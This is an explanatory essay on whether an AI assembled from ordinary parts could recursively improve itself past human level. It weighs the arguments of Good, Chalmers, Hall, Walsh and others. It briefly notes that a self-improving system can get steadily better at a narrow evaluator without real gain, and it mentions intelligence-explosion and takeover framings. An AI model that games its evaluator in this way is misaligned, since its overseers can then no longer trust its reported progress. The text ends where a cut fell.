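# Could a near-human AI built from existing components improve itself to superhuman levels?

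## What exactly is being asked?

An AI system improves itself when it raises its own ability or that of a successor it builds. If each gain makes the system better at producing the next one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and some companies now work towards it.

Much of that discussion starts from a machine that is already brilliant or was designed to improve itself. Here, suppose instead that a team connects existing software components, each well understood and none remarkable, and the resulting system turns out to be roughly as able as a person. Could that system make itself better than any person? A sceptic can argue that it has no way to do so, since its builders knew the same parts and were at least as clever. The reply is that the parts can be combined in other ways, and that better parts might replace them.

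### A system made of ordinary parts

An assembled system is built from existing components, with none invented for the purpose. One example has five components. The central one is a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. In this system the model is "frozen", meaning that its weights don't change after training. The other components are a search tool, which fetches documents; a code runner, which executes programs and returns their output; a memory store, which keeps notes between jobs; and a planner, which splits a job into steps and tracks them. Ordinary software passes text between the five.

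Suppose a user gives the system a company's accounts and asks why they do not balance. The planner splits the request into steps, which are to list the bank payments, list the invoices and compare the two. For each step, the software sends the model instructions and any relevant notes from the memory store. The model cannot open the files itself, but it can write a short program that does, and the code runner runs the program and sends back the result. If the result shows forty payments with no invoice, the software adds that text to the model's next input, and the model writes a search query about the company's rules on deposits. The loop continues until no steps remain. The software then saves a note to check deposits first next time.

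Everything around the model is its scaffold: the prompts (standing instructions that go with each request), the tools, the memory, the tests and the division of work. Many researchers say "harness" instead. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, use the scaffold to define an agent. A model that runs once is not an agent, and the same model inside a loop with tools and memory is. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the same division into symbols. Version k of an agent is

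A(k) = (M(k), H(k); E(k)),

where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment of tasks in which the agent works. Freezing the model means that M is the same for every k.

This raises the question of where the intelligence is. If it belongs to M alone, a system with a frozen model can never become more intelligent, however H changes, and there is little left to ask. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, argue for testing the whole system because developers often keep the inner workings private, the components may be hard to separate, and a score for the bare model would not show how the system performs in use. They admit that this policy has an odd result, rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. That isn't a problem here, because whether a system can outdo people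 depends on what the whole system can do, including with its tools.

### What the system could change

The scaffold is software, and the example system can write software, so the most obvious thing for it to work on is the arrangement of its own parts. It might send every draft answer back to the model to check for errors, or produce two plans and compare them before starting. Neither change alters the model itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes such changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model, though more dependent on context. A small program that the system writes and keeps for reuse is a borderline case, but it fits best under arrangement because the same model wrote it and the same code runner executes it.

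The system could go further and change the parts themselves. It could replace its search tool with a better one or install a newer model. It could also retrain the model on records of its successful jobs, which would change the weights, so the model would no longer be frozen.

A system can also run more copies of itself, or run faster, without changing its design. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, points out that a digital system can be copied perfectly, memories included, and that better hardware speeds it up. Whether this counts as greater intelligence depends partly on the definition. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stipulates that extra speed with no other relevant change does not count as extra intelligence. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, allow a single superintelligent system to consist of millions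 of instances. A thousand copies of the example system could go through a thousand companies' accounts in the time one copy needs for one, but it is much less clear that they could solve a problem that no copy could solve alone.

Finally, there is the process by which the system looks for improvements. Something has to propose a change, try it, judge the result and decide whether to keep it. Liu and colleagues name this mechanism the improver and write its work as

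X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k)).

The improver I takes the current version of some target X and feedback Φ, and produces the next version of X. In the example, X might be the prompt that opens every job, and Φ might be the number of old accounting problems, out of fifty, that the system solves with that prompt. The improver might be a routine that has the model write ten variants of the prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If the system then rewrites this routine so that the model studies the failed cases before writing any variants, the target is the improver itself.

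The fifty problems serve as the evaluator, the means of judging whether a change is an improvement. A benchmark or a person could also serve as the evaluator. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, arguing that "better" has no meaning without one. If the fifty problems are a poor sample of accounting work, the system can get steadily better at solving them without getting better at accounting.

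Later questions cover arrangement, parts, copies and the search process, in that order. They are separate because we can infer little about one from success with another. For example, a system might be very good at rewriting its prompts but unable to train a better model.

### Near-human and superhuman

"Near-human" means about as able as a competent professional across most intellectual tasks, though stronger at some and weaker at others. Several well-known definitions of human-level AI set a lower standard. Chalmers requires only the intelligence of an average human. Genewein and colleagues use the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, across ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A claim that human-level AI has arrived may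 therefore describe a system that is less able than near-human in this sense.

"Superhuman" is harder to define because there are two very different standards for it. The individual standard requires a system to be better than the best individual humans at most intellectual tasks, such as better than the best chemist at chemistry and better than the best translator at translation. The organisation standard requires it to beat a large, well-run body of experts. Genewein and colleagues use the second standard to define artificial superintelligence (ASI). The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should take a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise, in principle, build a superintelligent machine and have it solve the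 problem.

The two standards are far apart. A machine slightly better than the best living chemist would be superhuman in chemistry by the individual standard but far from it by the organisation standard, because a large pharmaceutical company would still outperform it at developing drugs. Anyone who says that a system "will surpass humans" should say which standard they mean. Below, "superhuman" on its own refers to the individual standard.

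A system that matched a good specialist in every field, but beat the best specialist in none, would still be near-human by the individual standard. It would also have a range that no human has, since no one person is a competent tax lawyer, chemist, programmer and translator. Genewein and colleagues allow that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of human-level AI and ASI.

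No existing system fits neatly into any of these levels, because AI in late 2026 exceeds people in some fields and trails them in others. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements that include new mathematical proofs and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also judge that current models are not yet general enough to count as human-level. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this uneven pattern "jagged". When they wrote in February, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Some of those failures may have been fixed in the ten months since.

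The unevenness itself looks more durable. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems along eight dimensions. General knowledge, language and social cognition ranked among the strongest, while planning of actions, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when out of sight) ranked among the weakest. The systems differed in overall level, but the order of their strengths was largely the same, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to one company's product.

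So "near-human" describes an uneven set of abilities, and a system's capacity to improve itself depends a good deal on which ones are strong. A system that was excellent at law but hopeless at software engineering would be in a poor position to improve itself, even if its average ability were impressive. A mediocre generalist that was superb at writing and testing programs would be much better placed.

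Chalmers frames this without a single measure of intelligence. His argument requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, that people can give a machine in greater measure than they have themselves. Increases in G must also bring proportionate increases in the ability to build systems with still more G. Finally, there must be another capacity H that people care about, such as a kind of reasoning, that rises when G rises enough. Whether any given H rises with G is a substantive question, and Chalmers thinks scientific ability is a more likely candidate than happiness.

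### The intelligence explosion and the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

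Good's argument begins with a machine that is already far above human level and does not explain how a near-human system would get there. Good only guessed, without a derivation, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellectual attainments at all, it seemed "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. The hardware Good described is close to today's language models with a code runner and a search tool. The machine would contain an artificial neural network, probably working closely with an ordinary computer, and might as well have a large information-retrieval installation too.

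In the early 2000s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a contrasting case, the "seed AI", which is designed from the start to understand and modify its own workings and so improve itself recursively. It may begin well below human level, and Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the useful work in the early stages. He also distinguished weak self-improvement from strong. Weak self-improvement resembles human culture, in which accumulated knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire but the brains that do the learning stay much the same. In strong self-improvement, the system improves the part of itself that does the improving.

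The example system lies somewhere between an ordinary program and a seed AI. Nobody designed it to understand itself, but, as Chen and colleagues note, both the agent and people can inspect and edit its scaffold. This gives it a kind of access to its own design that humans lack to theirs, although it cannot inspect or edit the frozen model. If the system only adds notes and useful programs to its memory store, which the same model then reads, its progress resembles that of human culture. That would be self-improvement of Yudkowsky's weak kind, which the history of human culture suggests can still have large effects.

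### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that an AI could improve itself may mean that it can improve at all, that it can surpass human level, or that its improvements help it make further improvements. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of the others.

The claim that a system can improve itself at all is modest. If the example system adds a checking step and then solves 35 of its 50 accounting problems instead of 30, it has improved by that measure, even if it never finds another change worth making.

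Passing human level requires more, and it need not involve self-improvement. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence has an equivalence premise (there will be AI at least as intelligent as people), an extension premise (AI of greater than human intelligence will soon follow) and an amplification premise (intelligence far beyond that will follow in turn). The question about the assembled system assumes something close to equivalence and concerns extension. But Chalmers's case for extension rests on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that its makers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human engineers could make all of those improvements. If they install a better model and the system overtakes the best humans, it has passed human level without improving itself.

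The distinctive claim of recursive self-improvement is that gains feed further gains, and a rising score is not enough to establish it. Liu and colleagues stress that a more capable agent is not necessarily better at producing the next improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes testing whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next change. The checking step passes this test if it catches errors in the code that the system writes to modify itself, but it probably fails if it only catches arithmetic slips in accounts.

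Feedback of this kind also doesn't guarantee that a system will get far. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains never stop, but together they raise the starting level by only about 21 percent. If the best humans are further ahead than that, the system never reaches them.

It also matters who does the improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technology at large, which could run through a research organisation of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers without any single program rewriting itself. Fully autonomous improvement is a stronger claim, and anyone who makes it should specify which parts of the work people still do. For the example system, the claim would need only a small qualification if an engineer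 approved each new prompt, but if the engineer thought of each prompt, the engineer would be doing the improving.

Most of the published research bears on the modest claim. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all of the 1,250 public papers in their sample, which date from 2024 to 2026, study "bounded self-refinement", their term for a system improving against a fixed, external evaluator. Very few examine systems that also change the criteria for improvement or the mechanism that produces it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratories doing the most advanced work publish only what they choose to.

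## Why might a system built from ordinary parts fail to surpass humans?

Sceptics doubt that a system assembled from existing parts could find any improvement that its builders missed. They have published parts of this argument, mostly as objections to an intelligence explosion and seldom about assembled systems. The numbered version below is a reconstruction.

1. Known parts: competent engineers already understood every component of the system.
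2. Prior effort: capable people have already worked to get the most out of those components.
3. Equal skill: the system is no better than those people at this kind of work.
4. So the system has no means of improving itself that those people lacked.
5. So the system will not become superhuman.

Chalmers discusses a closely related argument, which he calls "failure of takeoff". Intelligence far above the human level might be possible, and yet people might not be clever enough to build anything cleverer than themselves. A machine that merely equalled its builders would then be unable to do so either. Chalmers doubts that people are in this position, at least for capacities such as programming, but the possibility is coherent and needs an answer.

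### Evidence from animals and early programs

John Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) collected three arguments that no machine could improve itself without limit. Hall rejected their conclusion, mainly because the scientific community as a whole seems to keep learning without any visible bound. The arguments are still the best-developed support for the pessimistic side.

One argument draws on animals. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and there is a clear limit to the concepts any animal can form. Humans may have a similar limit at a higher level. They learn quickly in childhood, in well-defined phases, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No known mind, human or animal, improves itself without limit, so anyone who believes a machine could do so needs to explain how.

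Part of this argument no longer applies once a near-human system exists, because its builders have then made something as intelligent as themselves, which chimpanzees cannot do. Hall points out that this alone proves little, since that system could presumably build another equal, and the series could continue forever without any increase in intelligence. But the lack of a known system that has built something smarter than itself is also weak evidence that it can't be done. Hall notes that no engineered factory can reproduce itself, and that we might have concluded self-reproduction was impossible if living cells did not do it all the time.

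The argument from experience draws on half a century of failed attempts. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, one of the founding events of AI research, already listed self-improvement as a topic. Some of the programs that followed learned from experience, but only within an area their programmers had fixed in advance, while the others were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. The most promising, such as Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, worked well for a time and then stopped making progress. Many researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was an illusion and called the belief in it the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall conceded in 2007 that the experimental record supported them.

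The programs in that record were nowhere near human ability, and most could not do anything as general as read a paper about their own design. Hall thought the sceptics were generalising from systems below the level at which open-ended improvement would begin, if it begins at any level. That seems right, but it only weakens the old evidence and provides none that a more capable system would keep improving. Evolution is a better counterexample. It also searches, keeps what works and builds on it, yet it did not stall at single-celled life, as the logic of the bootstrap fallacy implies it should have.

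The third argument concerns inductive bias, the set of assumptions that lets a learner generalize beyond the cases it has seen. For example, a bookkeeping program that assumes unexplained payments are usually deposits will quickly learn to balance the accounts of a firm where that is true, but it may keep looking for deposits at a firm where the discrepancies come from currency conversion. Strong assumptions make learning fast but narrow, and make the learner more likely to settle at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse even though a much better solution exists further away. Weak assumptions avoid this but make learning too slow for sizable problems. So any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

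The conclusion may well be true, but it also applies to people. A limited learner can still be less limited than a human, and the argument gives no reason to place the limit at the human level. Local maxima are also less of a problem for a designer than for blind trial and error. A designer can do what Chalmers calls "hill-leaping", which means noticing a promising kind of system quite different from the present one and building it directly, even if some intermediate versions would not be improvements.

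All three arguments are against improvement without limit, which is a far stronger claim than the one at issue here. A system could improve for a while, pass the best humans, and then stop for good. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad similarly disputes the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, arguing that its defenders have not supported the growth assumptions it rests on. One can accept his entire argument and still expect a superhuman system.

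### Being good at a task and being good at improving

An argument by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), applies more directly to a system assembled from existing parts. Walsh accuses believers in an intelligence explosion of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at it. A program might use machine learning to get better at understanding texts or proving mathematical identities without being able to improve its learning algorithm. When Walsh wrote, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had transformed speech recognition and computer vision, but no speech recogniser had helped improve deep learning. The gains came from bigger networks, more data and the work of human designers. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning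 in general, and average IQ has risen only slowly over a century.

Walsh's distinction matters much more for some systems than for others. A speech recogniser's skill is useless for building speech recognisers, but a system that writes software well can use that skill to improve its own scaffold. The distinction still matters somewhat for such a system, because it could, like some engineers, write excellent code on request but have poor judgement about which changes are worth making. For a near-human system with strong engineering skills, though, the question is how much it could improve itself, since it would be surprising if it could not improve at all.

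Chalmers claimed that once machine learning has produced a human-level AI, "we" will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards. Walsh replies that there is no reason to think the system could improve its own algorithm, which slightly misses the point, since Chalmers was talking about what people could do. Walsh's other objection does address the claim: progress in learning algorithms has been neither rapid nor easy. Even so, Walsh expected in 2016 that AI would reach superhuman levels within 30 or 40 years, and suggested that people might have to program much of it "painfully". Walsh therefore sees a route past human intelligence, but questions whether machines, rather than people, will do the work and whether there will ever be runaway growth.

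In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy (2017) reviewed Walsh's arguments and judged this argument probably the strongest. He replied that a superintelligent system would surpass people in every field, including AI research, and so could improve its successors if improvement is possible at all. That reply works for a system that is already superintelligent, but it doesn't show that a system only as good as its builders could improve on itself.

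Yampolskiy also repeats an argument from a 2015 paper that such a system might be unable to improve itself. People already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but they do not understand how it produces their intelligence, let alone how to improve it, and the effects of upbringing make the problem harder. If human-level intelligence is not enough for humans to rewrite themselves, it may not be enough for a machine either. Yampolskiy adds that nobody knows how far above human ability a system would have to be to understand itself well enough.

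The comparison fits the language model fairly well, but the scaffold less so. Anyone with the file can read the model's weights, but nobody can fully explain them, much like a genome. Both people and the system can understand the scaffold, and a change to it may take minutes to make and test. By contrast, a change to an embryo's DNA would take about twenty years to show its effect on adult intelligence, and few societies would permit the experiment. Yampolskiy lists ease of editing among the advantages of software, along with the ability to copy a program and run it without rest.

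Improvement does not always require understanding either. Farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew about DNA. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that designing a system of greater than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution can reach intelligence by routes quite unlike the human one, so the people using them do not need that knowledge. Engineers who train language models today rely on this, because training adjusts the weights automatically and they do not have to know what each weight does.

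### Is assembly an extendible method?

Chalmers's argument for the step beyond human intelligence relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. The argument has three premises.

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

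Human-level AI will therefore lead to greater-than-human AI within decades, unless a disaster prevents it or the people or machines involved choose not to continue.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't easily be extended to create greater intelligence. Chalmers's example is biological reproduction. Parents can use it without knowing how it works, and they have no obvious way to improve it. If people have better sex, Chalmers writes, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". Genetic engineering might change that one day. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer, isn't extendible on its own either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, because programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers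 can usually refine a learning or evolutionary algorithm or run it for longer.

Premise 3 is open to dispute as well as premise 1, though Chalmers holds that premises 2 and 3 both follow from the definition. His human-level AI matches an average person, while the AI at the end of the argument must be more intelligent than anyone alive. A method could be easy to improve and yield somewhat more intelligent systems, but stop producing gains halfway between those two levels. The argument needs a method that can be extended far enough to cross the gap. The gap is smaller, but still exists, for a system that starts at the level of a competent professional.

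Assembling a system from components looks very different from reproduction. The people doing it choose every part and connection, and they can see what they have chosen. Unlike parents, they always have something definite to try. So assembly, like programming, is an extendible method, at least in form.

It is less clear how far assembly can be extended, because new arrangements and new parts have different limits. Builders who keep the same parts have to discover good new arrangements. They can also install better parts, but then assembly is extendible only because the method that produces those parts, usually machine learning, is extendible too. Moreover, a language model's early training somewhat resembles brain emulation, because it teaches the model to predict text that people wrote, and a better imitation of people is not obviously a better thinker. If a component's ability came only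 from imitation, there would be good reason to expect difficulty improving it near the human level.

An AI system can learn from sources other than human examples, as DeepMind showed in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used no data from human games. According to Scientific American, it played itself millions of times and within days could defeat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had already beaten the best human players. Its main ingredients, a neural network, a search procedure and learning by self-play, were all established techniques, and its engineers could not play Go at anything like that level. They had an unusual advantage, however, because the rules of Go determine who has won, and no such rule exists for most legal advice or scientific judgement. The example therefore cannot show that a general system would also surpass humans, but it does refute the idea that people can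 never use established techniques to build something better than themselves.

### McDermott's objection from computational complexity

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, raised the more technical objection that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. An example in NP is whether a lorry can visit every town on a list without exceeding a given distance. A proposed route is easy to check, but finding one may be very hard, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every list. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most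 computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P and NP are different.

If P and NP are different, and if extending a method means solving ever larger NP-complete problems in polynomial time, then extendible methods are impossible. The second assumption is the problem. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that McDermott had built this requirement into the definition. In his formal version, the program produced by each round of improvement must be able to solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size grows with each round. An intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves until it vastly outperforms people. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P and NP are probably different but denied that this counted against their argument.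 According to Muehlhauser, McDermott accepted the rebuttal.

People cannot quickly solve every case of an NP-complete problem, so a machine's failure to do so does not put it behind them. A dispatcher with forty deliveries, for example, settles for a decent route. A program that reliably found routes 3 percent shorter than the best dispatcher's would be superhuman at routing, even if it never proved that a route was the shortest possible.

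McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that surpassing human level does not require unlimited extension and that "small finite extendibility is enough". Reaching far greater intelligence would probably take new methods, which more intelligent systems might find. Chalmers adds that McDermott, though a sceptic, thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for a civilisation were also the maximum possible. The remaining disagreement is about how far particular methods can go, and complexity theory does not settle it.

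### Where the argument breaks

The premises of the reconstructed argument are mostly reasonable, but the problem is what people infer from them.

Engineers understand the components only in a limited sense. They know how to train a language model and roughly what it can do, but they cannot predict everything it will do when it is connected to a code runner and a memory store. The list of known parts also keeps growing. Magnus Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, observes that people build new tools with an enormous collection of existing tools, and that each new tool tends to join the collection. A system that could do nothing new with the current components may therefore have better ones within a year.

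The premise about prior effort has a bigger gap, because capable people can work on something without finishing it. If a team improved its system last month and expects to improve it again next month, there must still be improvements that people with the team's skill can find. A machine with equal skill should be able to find some of them too. To rule this out, the sceptic needs the much stronger premise that people have already found nearly every improvement worth finding. That is especially hard to believe of a new system, whose builders may have worked with the components for years but have had little time to tune the combination.

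The argument proves too much, because it would also have ruled out the near-human system a week before engineers built it. All the parts were already known, capable people had worked with them for years, and the engineers on the project were no cleverer than their predecessors. By the same reasoning, they had no means that others lacked and so would fail, but by assumption they succeeded. The argument would also rule out most progress in engineering, since each year's engineers are about as clever as last year's and start from parts that were already available.

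A sceptic who argues that the latest success used up the last good idea would need to explain why ideas ran out near human level, since that would otherwise be quite a coincidence. Walsh describes human intelligence as one point, or really a spread of points, on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and uses this to deny that anything dramatic must happen once machines pass it. The same observation counts equally against the view that improvement must stop there. Dependence on human text or human judges might explain why progress would end at this level, but the reconstructed argument includes neither.

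The last inference is also weak. Even if the system has no means that its builders lacked, it fails to become superhuman only if those means are insufficient for making a superhuman system, and nobody has shown that they are. The premises support the claim that the system has no unusual capabilities now, but the conclusion is that it has no way to gain them later. A student who starts with ordinary talents and an ordinary library can still become the world's leading authority on some small subject.

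A sceptic may fairly ask how such a system would surpass the best humans. Refuting an argument that this is impossible does not establish that a particular system will find the improvements it needs, and nothing said so far establishes that.

### One more scientist

The pessimistic argument is strongest on speed. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall imagines an AI computer scientist within the ordinary human range. It would "simply add one more scientist to the existing field", which is already trying to improve AI, and "won't speed things up much". Hall expected progress to speed up noticeably only when the total effort of AI systems began to rival that of the human research community. Any earlier boost would more likely come from the money and talent that a visible breakthrough attracts.

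A single near-human machine probably wouldn't transform the field merely by being switched on. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 researchers would need ten years to produce a superhuman system, and that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. Adding one more of equal skill would save about nine hours.

The result depends heavily on the size of the group, however. If only ten people in the world are working on a certain kind of assembled system, the machine is an eleventh, and ten years of work takes just over nine. The result also depends on there being only one machine, but software is easy to copy. Progress continues in either case. Hall's scientist joins a field that is already advancing, and Hall thought roughly a decade would separate the first general, self-improving AIs from AIs significantly more capable than humans. This is a reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't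 support the view that such systems could never surpass people.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, has a related doubt. Hanson describes a scenario in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in AI software. Its system soon becomes more effective at key tasks than the rest of the world combined, even though the rest of the world, including other AIs, is also innovating. Hanson has good reason to doubt this, but his doubt is about one project dominating the world and doesn't count against an AI surpassing an individual human.

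Hall also expected a slow start because he thought the first human-level systems would be bad at programming. Automatic programming was among the least developed branches of AI in 2007, so Hall inferred that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". This was a sensible extrapolation, but the forecast about programming was wrong. Programming became one of the things AI systems do best, years before anyone could claim that they matched people at everything. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that an individual developer can now write much more code in the same time with AI's help.

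The failure of this forecast matters because programming is the skill a system most needs to work on its own scaffold. Hall also suggested that the average human mind might fall just short of what open-ended improvement requires, while a research scientist's might not. The equal-skill premise is therefore least safe for the skills that self-improvement requires, which are the skills for which the pessimist's argument most needs it to hold.

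Writing programs is only part of self-improvement. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel, regards verification as the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. If an AI cannot tell whether its output is good or bad, improvement may halt after the first loop. The example system could write a hundred new versions of its planner in an afternoon, but without a reliable way to compare them, it would have no grounds for replacing the current one.

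## What can be gained by rearranging the same parts?

The sceptic is right that the builders knew the parts. The recombination reply is that most ways of connecting those parts may still be untried, because the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of parts.

Suppose a team has 20 modules, including several language models, search tools and checking programs, and wants to connect five different ones in a chain, each passing its output to the next. There are 20 choices for the first position, 19 for the second, and so on, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible chains. Testing one a minute without stopping would take about three and a half years. A minute per test is optimistic. If running each chain on fifty accounting problems takes an hour, testing them all would take 212 years. The count excludes loops, branches and different prompt wordings.

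Large numbers like this can mislead, because many of the chains are useless, such as one that formats the final report before it has fetched any documents. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the economist Charles Jones repeats a remark attributed to George Akerlof that most possible combinations are "like chicken ice cream". Engineers rule out such combinations without testing them. With so many chains, it is very unlikely that anyone has tried every sensible arrangement, but the count does not show whether a much better one exists or how hard it would be to find.

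### Judging the parts separately

The difficulty of the search depends more on whether the searcher can judge the parts one at a time than on the number of combinations. A design with ten slots and four options for each, such as four search tools or four versions of the planner's prompt, has 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take about two years. But if the best option for each slot is the same whatever fills the other nine, and the searcher can see how well each option does its own job, 40 tests are enough, which would take 40 minutes.

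Herbert Simon drew a similar contrast in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He described a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The faulty safe has just as many possible combinations, but the clicks let the searcher find each dial's setting separately.

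Simon's better-known example is about construction. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each. When the phone rings, Tempus has to put down the unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Each watch therefore takes 111 small assemblies, and when the phone rings Hora loses only the assembly in hand. If there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000, because Simon's shortcut undercounts the work in the assemblies that Hora completes. Hora's advantage is much smaller when interruptions are rarer. If the chance is 0.1 percent, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long.

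When a system edits its own scaffold, keeping the parts separate limits the damage from a failed change. If the search tool is its own module, a bad edit to it spoils the searches, and the system can restore the old version without touching anything else. If all the parts depend on one another, one bad edit may undo weeks of tuning.

Simon calls the helpful property near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer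 per room is enough to follow the whole building. Simon notes that very few imaginable systems have this property, but it is common in nature. His explanation is that complex things evolve much faster when they can form from stable intermediate pieces.

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023, translated from a 2018 paper), Koichi Takahashi asks whether an agent with a fixed amount of computing power could design an agent that is faster or more capable than itself. Takahashi's answer depends on whether the architecture is nearly decomposable. If it is, the search for a better design splits into subproblems that are orders of magnitude smaller, some within modules and others in the connections between them. But Takahashi points out that nobody had tested whether a nearly decomposable design could reach human-level ability.

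An assembled near-human system would only partly settle that, since it would have human-level ability and separate components, but near-decomposability requires the parts to affect one another weakly, and components that are separate in a diagram can still affect one another strongly. In the example system, the same frozen language model writes the plan, the code and the search queries. If a new planner prompt produces longer steps, the model may write worse code for them, and the best prompt for the coding step may then be different.

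*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how separable real systems are. The study kept the structure of several assembled systems fixed and varied which language model did each job. One system had to find the right entry in a table and then solve the puzzle written there, such as "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?" The answer is 49, because the comparison is true and counts as one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but got the comparison wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the puzzles but often picked the wrong entry. Either model did badly when it had both jobs. With Claude finding the entries and Gemini solving the puzzles, the system made no mistakes. Across the systems in the study, choosing a model for each job raised accuracy by 5 to 70 percent over using one model throughout. These models date from 2024,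 and current ones have other weaknesses, but rearrangement can produce similar gains whenever the available models are good at different things.

The study also shows why such gains are easy to miss. A search that changed one module at a time, keeping any change that raised the overall score, got stuck. If both modules have the wrong model, fixing one still leaves the final answer wrong, so the score does not rise and the search does not keep the change. In Simon's terms, the dial is in the right position but has not clicked. Chen, Davis and colleagues provided the missing signal by having another language model judge from each module's output whether it had done its job. *Optimas* (2025) describes a related method that learns to score each component by its estimated contribution to the whole, partly to avoid running the complete system for every trial.

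So engineers can create some of the separability they need if the judge of each part is reliable. But Chen, Davis and colleagues proved that their method finds the best allocation on the training examples only under certain assumptions, including that the ranking of models for a given module stays the same whatever the other modules use, and that improving one module never harms another. They acknowledge that real systems do not always behave this way, although the method still performed well in their experiments.

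In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara (2026) found that a system's performance depends jointly on its choice of models and its settings, which suggests that tuning them separately could miss good designs. The results also show that assembling components does not always add ability. Gravara's assembled systems cut costs by up to 71 percent and delays by up to 60 percent, but they were 2.5 to 4 percentage points less accurate than single large models.

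### Combinations that outdo their parts

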